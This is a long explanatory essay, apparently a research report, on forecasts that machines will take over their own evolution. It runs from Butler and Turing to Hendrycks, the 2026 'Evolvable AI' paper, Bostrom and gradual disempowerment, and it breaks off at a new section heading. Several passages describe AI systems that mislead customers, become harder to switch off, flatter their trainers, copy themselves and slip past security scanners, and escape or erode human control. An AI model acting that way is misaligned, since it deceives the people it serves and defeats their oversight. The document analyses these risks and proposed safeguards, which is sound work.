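# Will machines come to control their own evolution, and what would be left of human influence?

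## The forecast and the terms it depends on

Since the nineteenth century, writers have predicted that machines will reproduce and improve without human help, and that people will then stop deciding what happens on Earth. The prediction draws on Darwin's theory of evolution, and also on economics and politics, because machines spread when somebody pays for them or orders them built.

*Equal Rights*, one of a series of short essays on the science-blogging site Science 2.0, gives a plain version of the forecast. It predicts that biobots, robots and "massive artificial intelligences" will take control of their own evolution some time after the year 2100. According to the essay, humans will then no longer decide who has equal rights, and superhuman minds will decide how to treat what remains of humanity much as they decide how to treat crows.

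The essay is unsigned and undated, but the series it belongs to is almost certainly Alan Hoshor's *Requiem for Humanity* (2011), a 70-page paperback of essays self-published in May of that year. The book's synopsis covers the same ground, and a companion piece, Science 2.0's *Predestination*, ends with the words "Requiem for Humanity". Another, Science 2.0's *Ecology*, calls the text "this book" and describes Laurence Smith's *The World in 2050* (2010) as just published. The essay's "next 90 years" therefore run from about 2010 to 2100.

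Hoshor calls himself a generalist and his conclusions a prophecy, which is fair, since he offers no model or data for the takeover itself. He explains his late date in Science 2.0's *Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that a human brain runs all day on a couple of bananas, while the supercomputers of his time needed more than 50,000 times the energy. A humanoid robot would also have thousands of moving parts to wear out. He concludes that altering people will be cheaper than replacing them, so he expects "Technology Augmented Bioengineered" humans, with edited genes and brain implants, within about fifty years, and biobots after them. His argument for 2100 dates from 2011 and may not hold given what machines have learned to do since.

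Hoshor uses "biobot" to mean a descendant of engineered humans. From here on, this report uses the word in a more modest and useful sense, to mean a machine built wholly or partly from living cells.

### From Butler to Vinge

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea to a letter that the English author Samuel Butler published in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *The Origin of Species* appeared. Butler thought that people were creating their own successors, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He did not find this very alarming, because he reasoned that machines would probably treat people well as long as they needed people to feed and repair them.

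Butler kept changing his mind about machines. In a letter of 1865 he described them as extensions of the human body that would make people stronger and cleverer. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) was gloomier and added two arguments. The first was that machines need not reproduce one by one, since a whole industry of different machines can produce more machines, much as a flower needs a bee to reproduce. The second was that commerce drives this process, since people spend endless labour making machines "breed better and better" because they believe it pays. This account does not require machines to want anything, and it has aged better than the rest of the early literature.

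Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) gave English the word "robot". His robots are made of biochemical material, so they would now be called biobots. They do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but they lack the formula for the living substance, which their makers keep in a safe. When the robots revolt, that document is all the humans have left to bargain with. Čapek added the idea that people might control robots by controlling how they reproduce, and Taylor and Dorin found no other author of the period who engaged much with this idea.

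In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined humans replacing their body parts with synthetic ones until "mechanical man" carried evolution forward. He also imagined space colonies that build copies of themselves, diverge in design and compete for sunlight and asteroid material. Taylor and Dorin place him with Butler among those who thought people could control machine reproduction only by giving up technology. That fits poorly with a sentence they quote from him, in which he assumes that people would not let artificial life evolve freely outside experiments.

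Fiction writers of the same years added the idea that machine evolution could be fast. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) and John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines design their own offspring, and in Campbell's story evolution "overnight leaps ahead to new heights".

Mathematicians then took up the idea as a serious possibility. In a 1951 talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* and supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He added a candidate machine, the programmable computer. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, described the feedback loop. If designing machines is an intellectual task, then a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine still, and so on. Good called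 this an intelligence explosion. He attached the condition, which later retellings often drop, that the first such machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described the machines as our children and heirs, and welcomed their arrival. He also popularised the idea of the upload, a human mind copied into a computer and run there.

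At a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre in March 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. *One Singular Sensation*, by the magazine editor Glenn Zorpette in Scientific American, describes Vinge's essay as the manifesto widely credited with the idea of "the singularity", the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee by ordinary means. Hoshor quotes Vinge's opening words and keeps his conclusion, but sets the date more than seventy years later.

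The fact that people have repeated a fear for 150 years is weak evidence that it is justified, since it shows mainly that the fear is easy to imagine. Taylor and Dorin acknowledge that the works they collected, most of them by young white men, may have a dystopian slant. The history is still useful because it shows that these writers were predicting different things under one name, which still causes problems.

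### What selection needs

Evolution by selection is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how much they are copied. It does not require DNA or an intention to improve anything, so a joke can evolve this way. Somebody tells it to three friends, each friend retells it a little differently, and people repeat the short, memorable versions more often than the others. After a few years the joke in circulation is shorter and easier to remember than the original, although the people who told it were trying to get a laugh, not to improve the joke.

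Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, described how machines could evolve without people guiding them. Taylor and Dorin describe a paper he read to a Cambridge discussion club around 1867, in which he sketched a machine whose brain consists of wheels joined by bands. The bands tighten whenever two wheels turn together, so the machine learns by association. Marshall supposed that it could make others like itself, with slight accidental variations. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. Natural selection would then be in full operation, involving "only purely mechanical agencies".

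Success in such a process is called fitness, the rate at which a type is copied compared with its rivals. Small differences in fitness compound quickly. Suppose two designs start out equally common, and in each round of copying one leaves 11 copies for every 10 the other leaves. After 50 rounds, it outnumbers the other by 1.1 to the power of 50, or about 117 to one.

That sum doesn't measure whether the winning design is any good, and a crabgrass that covered the planet would count as very fit. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, made a similar point about tiny self-copying devices that might smother the living world. He wrote, in a passage that Hoshor reproduces in Science 2.0's *Anarchy and Evolution*, that such devices could be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable.

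Hoshor makes a stronger claim in that essay. He cites a 2010 University of Liverpool experiment in which researchers watched viruses infect bacteria over hundreds of generations. When the bacteria could evolve defences, the viruses evolved faster and became more diverse than when the bacteria could not. He infers that future machine species will need unconstrained competition to be robust. The experiment does not establish this. It concerns how quickly viruses change when their hosts change too, and does not address whether anyone will leave machines free to compete, which is the point in dispute.

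### Three meanings of "their own evolution"

Machines can evolve, in the sense just given, while people do all the copying. In a 1933 story by Laurence Manning, which appears in Taylor and Dorin's survey, alien robots laugh at humans for thinking themselves masters of their machines while they build new ones and improve them every year. For machines to take over their own evolution, something more has to pass from people to machines, and "take over" can mean any of three things.

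Machines might copy themselves. A computer virus already spreads from one computer to the next without anyone's help, though a person wrote it and chose what it does. Čapek's robots also come close to copying themselves, since they run the production line and stop only because they lack the recipe.

Machines might also design their successors, which is a separate skill from copying themselves. Bacteria copy themselves without designing anything, and a program that lays out a better computer chip can't manufacture it. In Science 2.0, Hoshor describes full self-design as a cycle in which a machine simulates new designs, builds prototypes, measures how they do in competition with others, and uses the results in the next round. He thinks the cycle could achieve in weeks what took biology hundreds of thousands of years. In 2018 Taylor and Dorin knew of no serious scientific work on self-designing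 machines, though they found plenty on machines that repair themselves.

Or machines might set the aims of their successors. Campbell's story *The Machine* (1935) shows the difference. A people on a distant planet order a thinking machine to make better versions of itself, which is self-design to a human specification. The resulting machine looks after them so well that they decay and begin to worship it. It then decides, without having been asked to consider the question, that its presence harms them, and it leaves.

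Hoshor writes that once intelligent machines design themselves, their goals "will no longer be human based". That may turn out to be true, but the step from designing themselves to setting their own goals needs an argument. An engineering firm designs what its client orders, and machines might likewise design their successors to human orders. Hoshor himself agrees elsewhere in the series that intelligent machines will have no need of fear or desire, and will simply do jobs such as navigating vehicles and predicting the weather.

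The two statements are consistent only if something supplies the aims that the first engineers left out. Selection could supply them: among Marshall's wheeled machines, those that happen to seek fuel outlast those that do not, and after enough generations there is a population of fuel-seekers that nobody specified. People could also write the specification but be unable to check whether a design they cannot understand meets it. Either could happen, but neither follows from self-design alone. If people still set the aims and can enforce them, they have lost much of the work to machines but still decide its purpose.

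### Losing control and losing influence

Control is the power to decide what happens and to reverse the decision later. The power to reverse matters as much as the power to decide. A government that hands its army to a machine it can never switch off can make no further decisions about the army, so it has lost control of it.

Human influence is much broader than control. It covers any effect of human choices or values on the future, including effects that last after control has gone. A woman who leaves her house to an animal shelter controls nothing after she dies, but the house shelters dogs for years because she cared about animals. Machines that ran the world without consulting anyone might still use human languages, follow human laws or protect people because their makers built them to. This influence could be large or trivial, and it could be bad, as when a dictator's values outlast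 him.

Uploaded minds make it harder to judge how much human influence would remain. If a copied mind counts as a person, then a world of computers might contain much human influence and even human control. Hoshor dismisses the idea and asks what use a future world would have for "digitally stored brains". One could ask whom they would need to be useful to, but it is still a real question who would pay to keep them running.

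Forecasts of machine takeover also conflate three outcomes for humans: they might die out, survive without control, like Butler's horses and dogs, or hold a shrinking share of the world's resources. The third is compatible with getting richer. If total wealth grows a hundredfold and the human share falls from all of it to 5 per cent, people own five times as much as before. People can also have wealth without control, like a rich child whose money is managed by a trustee, or considerable control without much wealth, like a judge on a modest salary.

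Hoshor does not distinguish human survival from human control. In one paragraph of the Science 2.0 essay on equal rights, he writes about how the new minds will treat the "remnants of humanity", and also about a time when "we won't be around". Perhaps "we" means only his readers, who will be dead by 2100 in any case. The synopsis of *Requiem for Humanity* is clearer, though by accident. It compares the future to a tiger that we are riding, and hopes that we can "hold on and maybe even steer". Holding on represents survival and steering represents control, and a rider can hold on without steering.

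Writers who take the forecast seriously disagree about nearly all of this. Some argue that competition between companies, between states and eventually between machines will give control to whatever machines spread fastest, whether or not anyone wants that. Others expect economies, governments and cultures to gradually stop needing people, and so stop serving them, without any seizure of power. More sceptical writers reply that people will go on choosing which machines to copy, as farmers choose which animals to breed, and that machines will evolve to suit their owners. Others agree that the danger is real but think people can keep the future under human direction by acting together. A few would not mind machines succeeding humans, because they regard machines as worthy heirs or expect people to merge with them.

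## The case that competition passes control to machines

Samuel Butler thought that machines would keep improving because people profit from improving them. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, builds on much the same idea in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His premises are that natural selection may become the main force shaping AI systems, because competition will erode the safety measures meant to restrain it, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and people could lose control to them even if most developers are careful and decent.

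In the technical sense used here, an organism or program is "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A male lion often kills cubs that another male fathered, because their mother will then mate with him sooner. A gene that made male lions kind to all cubs would not last long. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense too. By this definition, a dishwasher that replaces a kitchen porter is also selfish, so the term is less alarming than it sounds.

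### Whether selection applies to AI

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated the three conditions for selection given earlier: variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three. They vary because users such as armies and banks want different things from them. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and training methods, even when they train a system from scratch. Some systems spread further than others because more customers buy them and more rivals imitate them.

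He also points out that the Price equation, the standard formula for how the average of a trait changes over time, contains no reference to genes or biology. If each copy has exactly the trait of its original, the equation reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is fitness, a bar marks an average and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far fitness and the trait go together. Suppose half of all AI sales agents will mislead a customer when it pays, and half never will. Suppose also that for every 10 copies buyers make of an honest agent, they make 12 of a misleading one. If an honest agent has a fitness of 1 and a misleading one 1.2, average fitness is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.05. The misleading share therefore rises by about 4.5 percentage points in a single round, from 50 to 54.5 per cent, and it goes on rising for as long as the advantage lasts.

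But the advantage is an input to this calculation, which gives no reason to expect that misleading agents will sell better. The three conditions are also very easy to meet. Teapots vary, new teapots resemble old ones, and some designs outsell others, yet teapots aren't dangerous. Hendrycks answers that selection becomes dangerous when it acts on agents, meaning systems that can plan and act flexibly in the world. That seems right, but then most of the argument depends on what competition rewards in an agent.

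### What competition rewards

Hendrycks imagines two companies that give their AI agents slightly different orders. One tells its agent not to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things the first can't. It may obey the law nearly all the time and still earn more over a year. Other companies then copy the agent that earned more.

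Companies would also hand over decisions bit by bit. At first a manager checks every advertising plan the AI system produces. After a year without a mistake, the checking looks like a waste of money, so she stops. Later she finds it quicker to ask for "a new campaign" than to describe one, and quicker still to give the system a budget and let it hire people. Each step is sensible by itself, and a company that refuses it has higher costs than its rivals. Hendrycks thinks governments face the same pressure from rival states and will end up delegating military decisions too.

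Some traits would spread without anybody choosing them. Suppose a company has one AI system that it can easily switch off and another that runs the payroll, the stockroom and the phones. When the company wants to save money, it will switch off the first, so the system that is harder to remove lasts longer. Appearing useful can help a system last as much as being useful does. People train AI systems by rewarding answers they believe are true, which also rewards a system for agreeing with their mistakes.

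In the last step of the argument, AI systems begin to develop their own successors. People then have less say over what the next generation is like, and the generations come faster. Hendrycks suggests that millions or even billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. That would need much faster methods than today's, since developers take months to train a large system. But parts of a system, such as its written instructions, can already change in minutes.

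Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition is eroding safety. At each stage of that history, developers gained performance but lost some understanding of what they had built. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could read. AlphaZero, developed in the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody wrote down how it chose its moves. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had gotten it to explain how to build a bomb.

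This history shows that developers will trade understanding for performance, but not that selection has made AI systems selfish, because AlphaZero is no harder to switch off than Deep Blue was. One of Hendrycks's own examples of evolution outside biology counts against his argument, because people did the selecting and got a better browser. Internet Explorer had the backing of Microsoft's monopoly, but users found it slow and insecure and moved to Chrome. Microsoft issued the final version of Internet Explorer in 2022.

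The step from competition to bad traits is therefore the weakest in the argument. Buyers want agents they can trust, and a company whose agent lies to the tax office has reason to worry that it may also lie to the company. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make roughly this objection in *The Selfish Machine?*, where they argue that people are still breeding AI systems for obedience. Hendrycks is more convincing about cases where the buyer can't tell a good system from one that only looks good, or where somebody else is harmed. He compares AI companies to successful firms that pollute, and customers have seldom stopped pollution by switching to other firms.

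He also considers whether AI systems might evolve to be kind, since animals sometimes help each other even when it harms them. He doubts it, because once a few selfish individuals appear in a population of altruists, they accept help without giving any, and they multiply. For the same reason, he thinks a few responsible developers can't solve the problem, since others will build systems with fewer ethical constraints and win the customers.

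### Breeders and ecosystems

Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, evolutionary biologists in Hungary, and Luc Steels, a Belgian specialist in AI and robotics, make the evolutionary argument more carefully in *Evolvable AI*. The paper appeared in April 2026 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. By evolvable AI they mean AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can evolve by selection. They think such systems may soon emerge from existing trends.

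Much of the paper depends on distinguishing two ways this could happen. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems get copied, like a farmer choosing which cows to breed. In the ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment and nobody sets a goal. The systems that copy themselves most become the most common, even if they're a nuisance to everyone.

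Programmers have bred software since the 1960s by making many variants of a program, testing them and copying the best. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a news account of the paper, describes AutoML-Zero, a project that evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations. Some of these programs contained central ideas of machine learning that researchers had already discovered.

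The paper's main example of an artificial ecosystem is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Ray filled part of a computer's memory with small programs that copied themselves and competed for space and processing time. He gave them no task. Before long, parasites evolved that saved resources by leaving out the copying instructions and using those of their neighbours. The hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs appeared, and then cheats invaded them.

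Tierra is good evidence that selfish behaviour can arise in software without anybody designing it. But Ray wrote the first self-copying program and put it in an environment where all it could do was copy itself. His experiment shows what happens after people give up control of copying, but not whether they will give it up.

Müller and colleagues think people are drifting towards giving up control. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, alter and redistribute a copy. Müller and colleagues say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", in a passage quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. A company may select its model for obedience, but a social media platform then selects versions that hold people's attention, and criminals select versions that get past filters. Each later stage can bring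 back traits that the company bred out. Boudry replies that people are still choosing what to copy at every stage, so they are many breeders with different tastes rather than an ecosystem.

### Why breeding might not be safe either

Even if people keep choosing which AI systems to breed, Müller and colleagues argue that this differs from breeding cattle. Farmers have selected animals for milk, meat and fur, and a cow that gives more milk is no harder to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is what gives people power over cows. Success would therefore shrink the advantage that keeps developers in control.

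Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added a second reason in July 2026, in *Reply to Boudry*, after Boudry published a criticism in the same journal. They argue that people will have to judge complicated AI systems by their behaviour, because nobody will understand how the systems work inside. Tests of behaviour are bad at finding rare failures. Suppose a system does something catastrophic once in every million uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and so could select it without noticing the danger. A billion uses would then produce about a thousand catastrophes.

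According to The Brighter Side, the paper nevertheless rates catastrophe as less likely under breeding than in an ecosystem. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues suggest that a system that deceives people gains leverage over them, and could use it to acquire more abilities, including copying itself with variations. An ecosystem could then grow out of a breeding programme. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, though they accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour.

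### How software could evolve faster than organisms

Biological evolution is slow partly because it depends on random mutation. Most mutations are useless or harmful, and an animal can't pass on through its genes the knowledge or strength it gains in its lifetime.

Software has fewer of these limits. An AI system could add what it has learned to the version that gets copied, so its successors start with the improvement. Developers already store new skills in adapters, small add-on modules that can move between models, and they merge whole models to combine their abilities. A system that can program might also search public code libraries for a function it lacks, work out whether it would help, and install it.

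Bacteria do something similar when one species picks up a gene for antibiotic resistance from another. The Brighter Side reports that the paper also compares this to cancer, which switches back on growth programs that the body used when it was developing. Copying could make evolution much faster. If a useful function needs ten changes that do nothing until all ten are in place, random mutation may never produce it, while a program that copies the finished function gets all ten at once.

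This is one of the better parts of the case because it doesn't depend on any claim about what goals machines will have. It slightly weakens the analogy with natural selection, since a system that reasons about which code to install is doing engineering, and the result depends on its goals as well as on what survives. Selection would still determine which of these self-improving systems became common.

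### Why imperfect control selects for escape

Müller and colleagues also argue that any imperfect limit on copying will favour the systems best able to get round it. Doctors have seen this with antibiotics. A drug kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones with more food and room, so their descendants take over.

The same thing can happen quickly in software. In a hypothetical case, a million copies of a self-copying program are loose on the internet, and ten have a change that hides them from security scanners. A scanner removes 99.99 per cent of the visible copies, normally an excellent result. About 100 visible copies and all 10 hidden ones remain, so the hidden type has gone from one in 100,000 to about one in 11. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the scanner runs again, about 91 visible copies survive alongside some 91,000 hidden ones, and the scanner is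 nearly useless.

The hidden copies would have stayed rare if the scanner had never run, and a scanner that caught every copy would have solved the problem. The example assumes that some copies can already hide, that survivors can multiply before anyone responds, and that nobody improves the scanner. Boudry disputes the last assumption, since security engineers do improve their scanners, but he agrees that evolving programs would be very hard to stamp out once they were loose.

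Such programs would not need to be cleverer than people to do harm. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, announced the paper in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, which gives the example of the rabies virus. The virus has no brain, yet it manipulates the behaviour of mammals. The researchers expect trouble even without manipulation, because AI systems and people use some of the same resources. A program that is good at copying itself will eventually divert resources that people need, and electricity is an obvious candidate.

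### A new major transition

The paper's subtitle calls evolvable AI a threat of "a new major transition in evolution". The term "major transition" comes from a 1995 book by Szathmáry and the British biologist John Maynard Smith. It refers to rare events that changed how living things store and pass on information and made much greater complexity possible. For example, separate genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells joined into animals and plants. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly four billion years.

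Müller and colleagues see early signs of another. AI systems are becoming more complex, adapters and merged models give them new ways to pass on traits, and teams of AI agents are beginning to work as single units. But Müller and colleagues say that AI systems still depend on people to maintain them, and that their evolution is not yet open-ended because developers limit where and how they run.

Some biologists would want more before calling AI a major transition in the stricter sense. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is stored from changes that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. When cells formed animals, selection began to act on whole animals, and a liver cell could no longer survive on its own. A team of AI agents that developers can take apart and reassemble is not yet a unit of that kind.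 Whether AI counts as a major transition is partly a question of definition, and people could lose control either way. Szathmáry fears that evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans".

### Three places to interrupt the process

Selection requires copying, inheritance and differences in success, and Müller and colleagues propose a control for each. To control copying, humans would have to give approval before an AI system could deploy itself or run on new machines. To control inheritance, developers would record where adapters and merged models came from and review them before reuse. To change which systems succeed, regulators would require routine tests for deception, so that deceptive systems fared worse than honest ones.

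Controls on heredity and selection matter because copying is so hard to control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers think human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete", a standard very few regulations have ever met. A program that escapes this control will get better at escaping only if it can pass on useful changes. Tests for deception are less certain to help, because a test that catches most deceptive systems also selects for the ones that can pass it.

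Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but object that nobody has said how to measure it. A regulator would need to know when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the whole arrangement around it.

Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, defend early action with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. This is a reasonable argument for cheap measures such as keeping records of where models came from, but it does not make the forecast more probable. They also say that their own intuition agrees with Hendrycks's and that this should alarm people, even though their article's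 title warns against leaving the matter to intuition.

### Minds that competition might remove

Hendrycks and Müller's group are mainly concerned with machines that harm people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked what unchecked competition would do to minds in general. He wanted to undermine the comfortable belief that evolution, having produced us, will keep producing things worth having, but he did not claim to know that the result would be bad.

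His first scenario, the mindless outsourcers, begins with uploaded human minds. An upload that needs to do its accounts could use its own arithmetic or rent a module that does arithmetic better and costs less. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more customers, so they earn more, and the standard spreads. The upload then rents a module for language, and finally one that examines its goals and makes its decisions. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and others gradually outcompete them.

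This process may end in a complex economy of modules with no minds like ours in it, and perhaps nobody conscious at all. Bostrom admits that it might stop early, because the parts might have to fit together so closely that complete minds still work better than separate modules. Businesses make a similar choice between employing an accountant and hiring an accounting firm, and many still employ accountants. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of minds, and Bostrom claims no more than that.

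In his second scenario, all work and no fun, the workers stay conscious but competition removes most of what makes life enjoyable. People like jokes, music, games and friendship because enjoying them helped their ancestors. If those tastes stop being an advantage, agents without them will do more work and make more copies of themselves. The future might then consist of drudgery aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

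An obvious reply is that evolution produced humour to begin with. Many biologists explain such behaviour as display: a peacock's enormous tail shows that he is healthy enough to carry it, and a person's wit shows that he has a good brain. Future minds might keep their wit for the same reason. Bostrom thinks this is possible but gives several reasons for doubt. Much display serves to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need in order to reproduce. There may also be easier ways to prove one's quality. A bank deciding on a loan, for example, relies on financial records more than on the applicant's expensive watch, and an auditor who could inspect an upload directly wouldn't need a display of its talents. Some displays also aren't worth preserving, such as ceremonies in which chiefs competed by destroying their own property.

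### Why the present may be misleading

Bostrom argues more broadly that human nature is out of evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that people's desires no longer match what would spread their genes fastest. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his free time donating to sperm banks. Hardly anyone does, because people evolved a desire for sex and a fondness for children but little desire for descendants in the abstract. Contraception then allowed people to have sex without having children.

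If technology stood still, selection would slowly close the gap. It would favour people who want large families or dislike contraception, and cultures that encourage them. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious community opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

The gap has had pleasant consequences. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. For two centuries it has, partly because people have had fewer children than they could and partly because children take so long to grow up. Uploads and AI systems would remove the second limit, since a copy is an adult as soon as it is running. Bostrom thinks their numbers could double in days. A population that doubled every ten days would grow about a hundred-billion-fold in a year if there were enough hardware. No economy could keep up, so average income would fall until copies earned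 barely enough to keep running. An agent that spent a tenth of its income on music could then no longer cover its running costs.

This is Bostrom's strongest argument, because it explains why two hundred years of rising living standards are poor evidence about a world of copyable workers. But it assumes that somebody would make copies whenever it was profitable. A few people inclined to do so would be enough to start with, since their copies would share the inclination.

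### How quickly a small share becomes a large one

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for conscious beings that spend some of their resources on things worthwhile in themselves, and he describes two ways they could lose. They could die out as competitors took their resources, or they could survive, perhaps without shrinking in number, while their share of the world's wealth fell towards zero.

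Simple arithmetic shows how the second could happen to people. Suppose that people run 99 per cent of all economic activity and machines run 1 per cent. Human-run activity grows at 3 per cent a year and machine-run activity at 10 per cent, both continuously. After t years the ratio of machine-run to human-run activity is

M / H = (0.01 / 0.99) × e^(0.07t)

The 0.07 is the difference between the two growth rates. Machines have half the total when the ratio reaches 1, which happens when e^(0.07t) equals 99, or after about 66 years. They have 99 per cent when the ratio reaches 99, which takes twice as long, about 131 years.

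| Years | Machine share | Human-run activity, compared with its start | Machine-run activity, compared with its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 34 | 10% | 2.8 times | 31 times |
| 66 | 50% | 7.2 times | about 710 times |
| 131 | 99% | 51 times | about 500,000 times |

In this example, machines run less than a tenth of the economy for the first 34 years, so a sensible person might conclude that little is changing. People also never get poorer, because human-run activity keeps growing throughout and is about seven times its original size by the time machines run half the economy.

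The result depends heavily on the growth rates staying constant. If machine-run activity grew at 4 per cent instead of 10, machines would need about 460 years to reach half. The starting share matters much less, since starting at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent adds only about 33 years. Growth of 10 per cent would also be hard to sustain for 131 years, by which time machine-run activity would be about 5,000 times the size of the entire starting economy. It might run short of energy, land or customers well before then.

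The example also assumes that no resources pass between the two sides. If a tax each year moved resources worth 2 per cent of machine-run activity into human-run activity, the human share would settle at about 29 per cent, which is 2 divided by the 7-point gap in growth rates. Resources could also move the other way. Bostrom doubts that property rights would protect the slower side for ever, since a much richer group could take what it wanted by force or persuade governments to change the law in its favour.

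Finally, the example assumes that no rule stops the faster type from spreading. A single country could make such a rule, but Bostrom expects that its economy would fall behind those of countries without one, and that its government might drop the rule early if it foresaw this. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could hold the faster type back permanently.

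## The case that human influence fades without any seizure of power

People could lose their influence over the future even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen in small steps, as economies, states and cultures stop needing people.

They use the word "alignment" for the degree to which something does what people want, and they apply it to institutions as well as machines. A hospital that cures its patients is well aligned in this sense, and one that keeps them ill to collect the fees is not. The argument consists of six claims:

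1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them aligned partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly just by doing the work and thinking that these systems can't run without.
3. If machines do the work and thinking instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where an institution already rewards something that is bad for people, AI systems will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
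5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so trouble in one can spread to the others.
6. If all of them drift away from human wishes together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument rests mostly on the idea that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. A dictator who despises his subjects still needs them to harvest the wheat, mend the roads and guard the palace, so he can't let them all starve. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states have done abhorrent things to their own citizens. But even the cruellest states depended on people, which limited how long they could fail to meet basic needs. This limit is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

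Farmers fed horses to pull their ploughs, and kept far fewer once they had tractors. Unlike horses, people have votes, property and lawyers, but it is unclear how much these would protect people whom nobody needed any more.

### Wages and customers

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues put the share that pays for labour at about 60 per cent. The workers who earn this money are also consumers. A nurse spends some of her wage on coffee, which gives farmers, shippers and cafés a reason to supply it, whether or not they care about her. If a machine does her job, the money that paid her wage goes to whoever owns the machine.

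When earlier machines took people's jobs, people found other ones, but those machines did only particular tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. An AI system could eventually do both, as well as any new job a displaced bookkeeper might move into.

Competition pushes companies towards such systems, as Hendrycks also argued, and so does the cost of employing people. A new employee needs years of training, and the employer must pay a minimum wage and payroll taxes and follow safety rules. An AI system can copy its skills in minutes, and few of those requirements apply to it. Expectations speed up the shift. A student who thinks machines will do all the translating by the time she graduates won't study translation, and employers who agree with her won't train translators. The resulting shortage of translators gives employers another reason to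 buy AI systems.

Wages might rise for a while first. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, pay grows while machines take over the early tasks, then collapses before they take over the last ones. Workers in that economy would get their best pay rises shortly before losing their jobs, so good wages wouldn't show that their jobs were safe.

People would also lose some of their deliberate influence over companies. A strike would threaten an employer much less if the strikers could be replaced within hours, and a boycott would hurt less if consumers accounted for a smaller share of sales. People might live well on dividends or benefits while this happened, or they might become too poor to buy food.

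The argument is weaker on the demand side. If people own the machines, they receive the profits and decide how to spend them, so human wishes would still drive the economy, though fewer people's wishes would count. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners would also have to delegate their investment and purchasing decisions, because markets would move too fast for them. That is plausible for trading shares, but owners don't need to act quickly to decide what they want for themselves, such as a bigger house.

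### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Rulers have usually needed taxpayers and soldiers, who can ask for something in return. Kulveit and colleagues draw here on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought this was a major reason states became more responsive to their citizens. Governments also paid for schools partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies.

Rulers' dependence on their people isn't enough by itself to protect them, since the Russian tsars depended on millions of serfs and treated them terribly. But it does give people some protection. Even members of the secret police have relatives outside the force, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A clerk can delay an unjust order or point out that it makes no sense.

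AI systems could collect information on every citizen, fly armed drones and process permits without the people who now do such work. They might also draft laws too complicated for citizens to understand without AI help. Governments would have good reasons to adopt these systems, since replacing human officials would remove the risk of those officials taking bribes or plotting against ministers, and a country that refused might fall behind its rivals. Citizens might also be pleased at first, because crime would fall and permits would arrive on time.

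### The making and spreading of ideas

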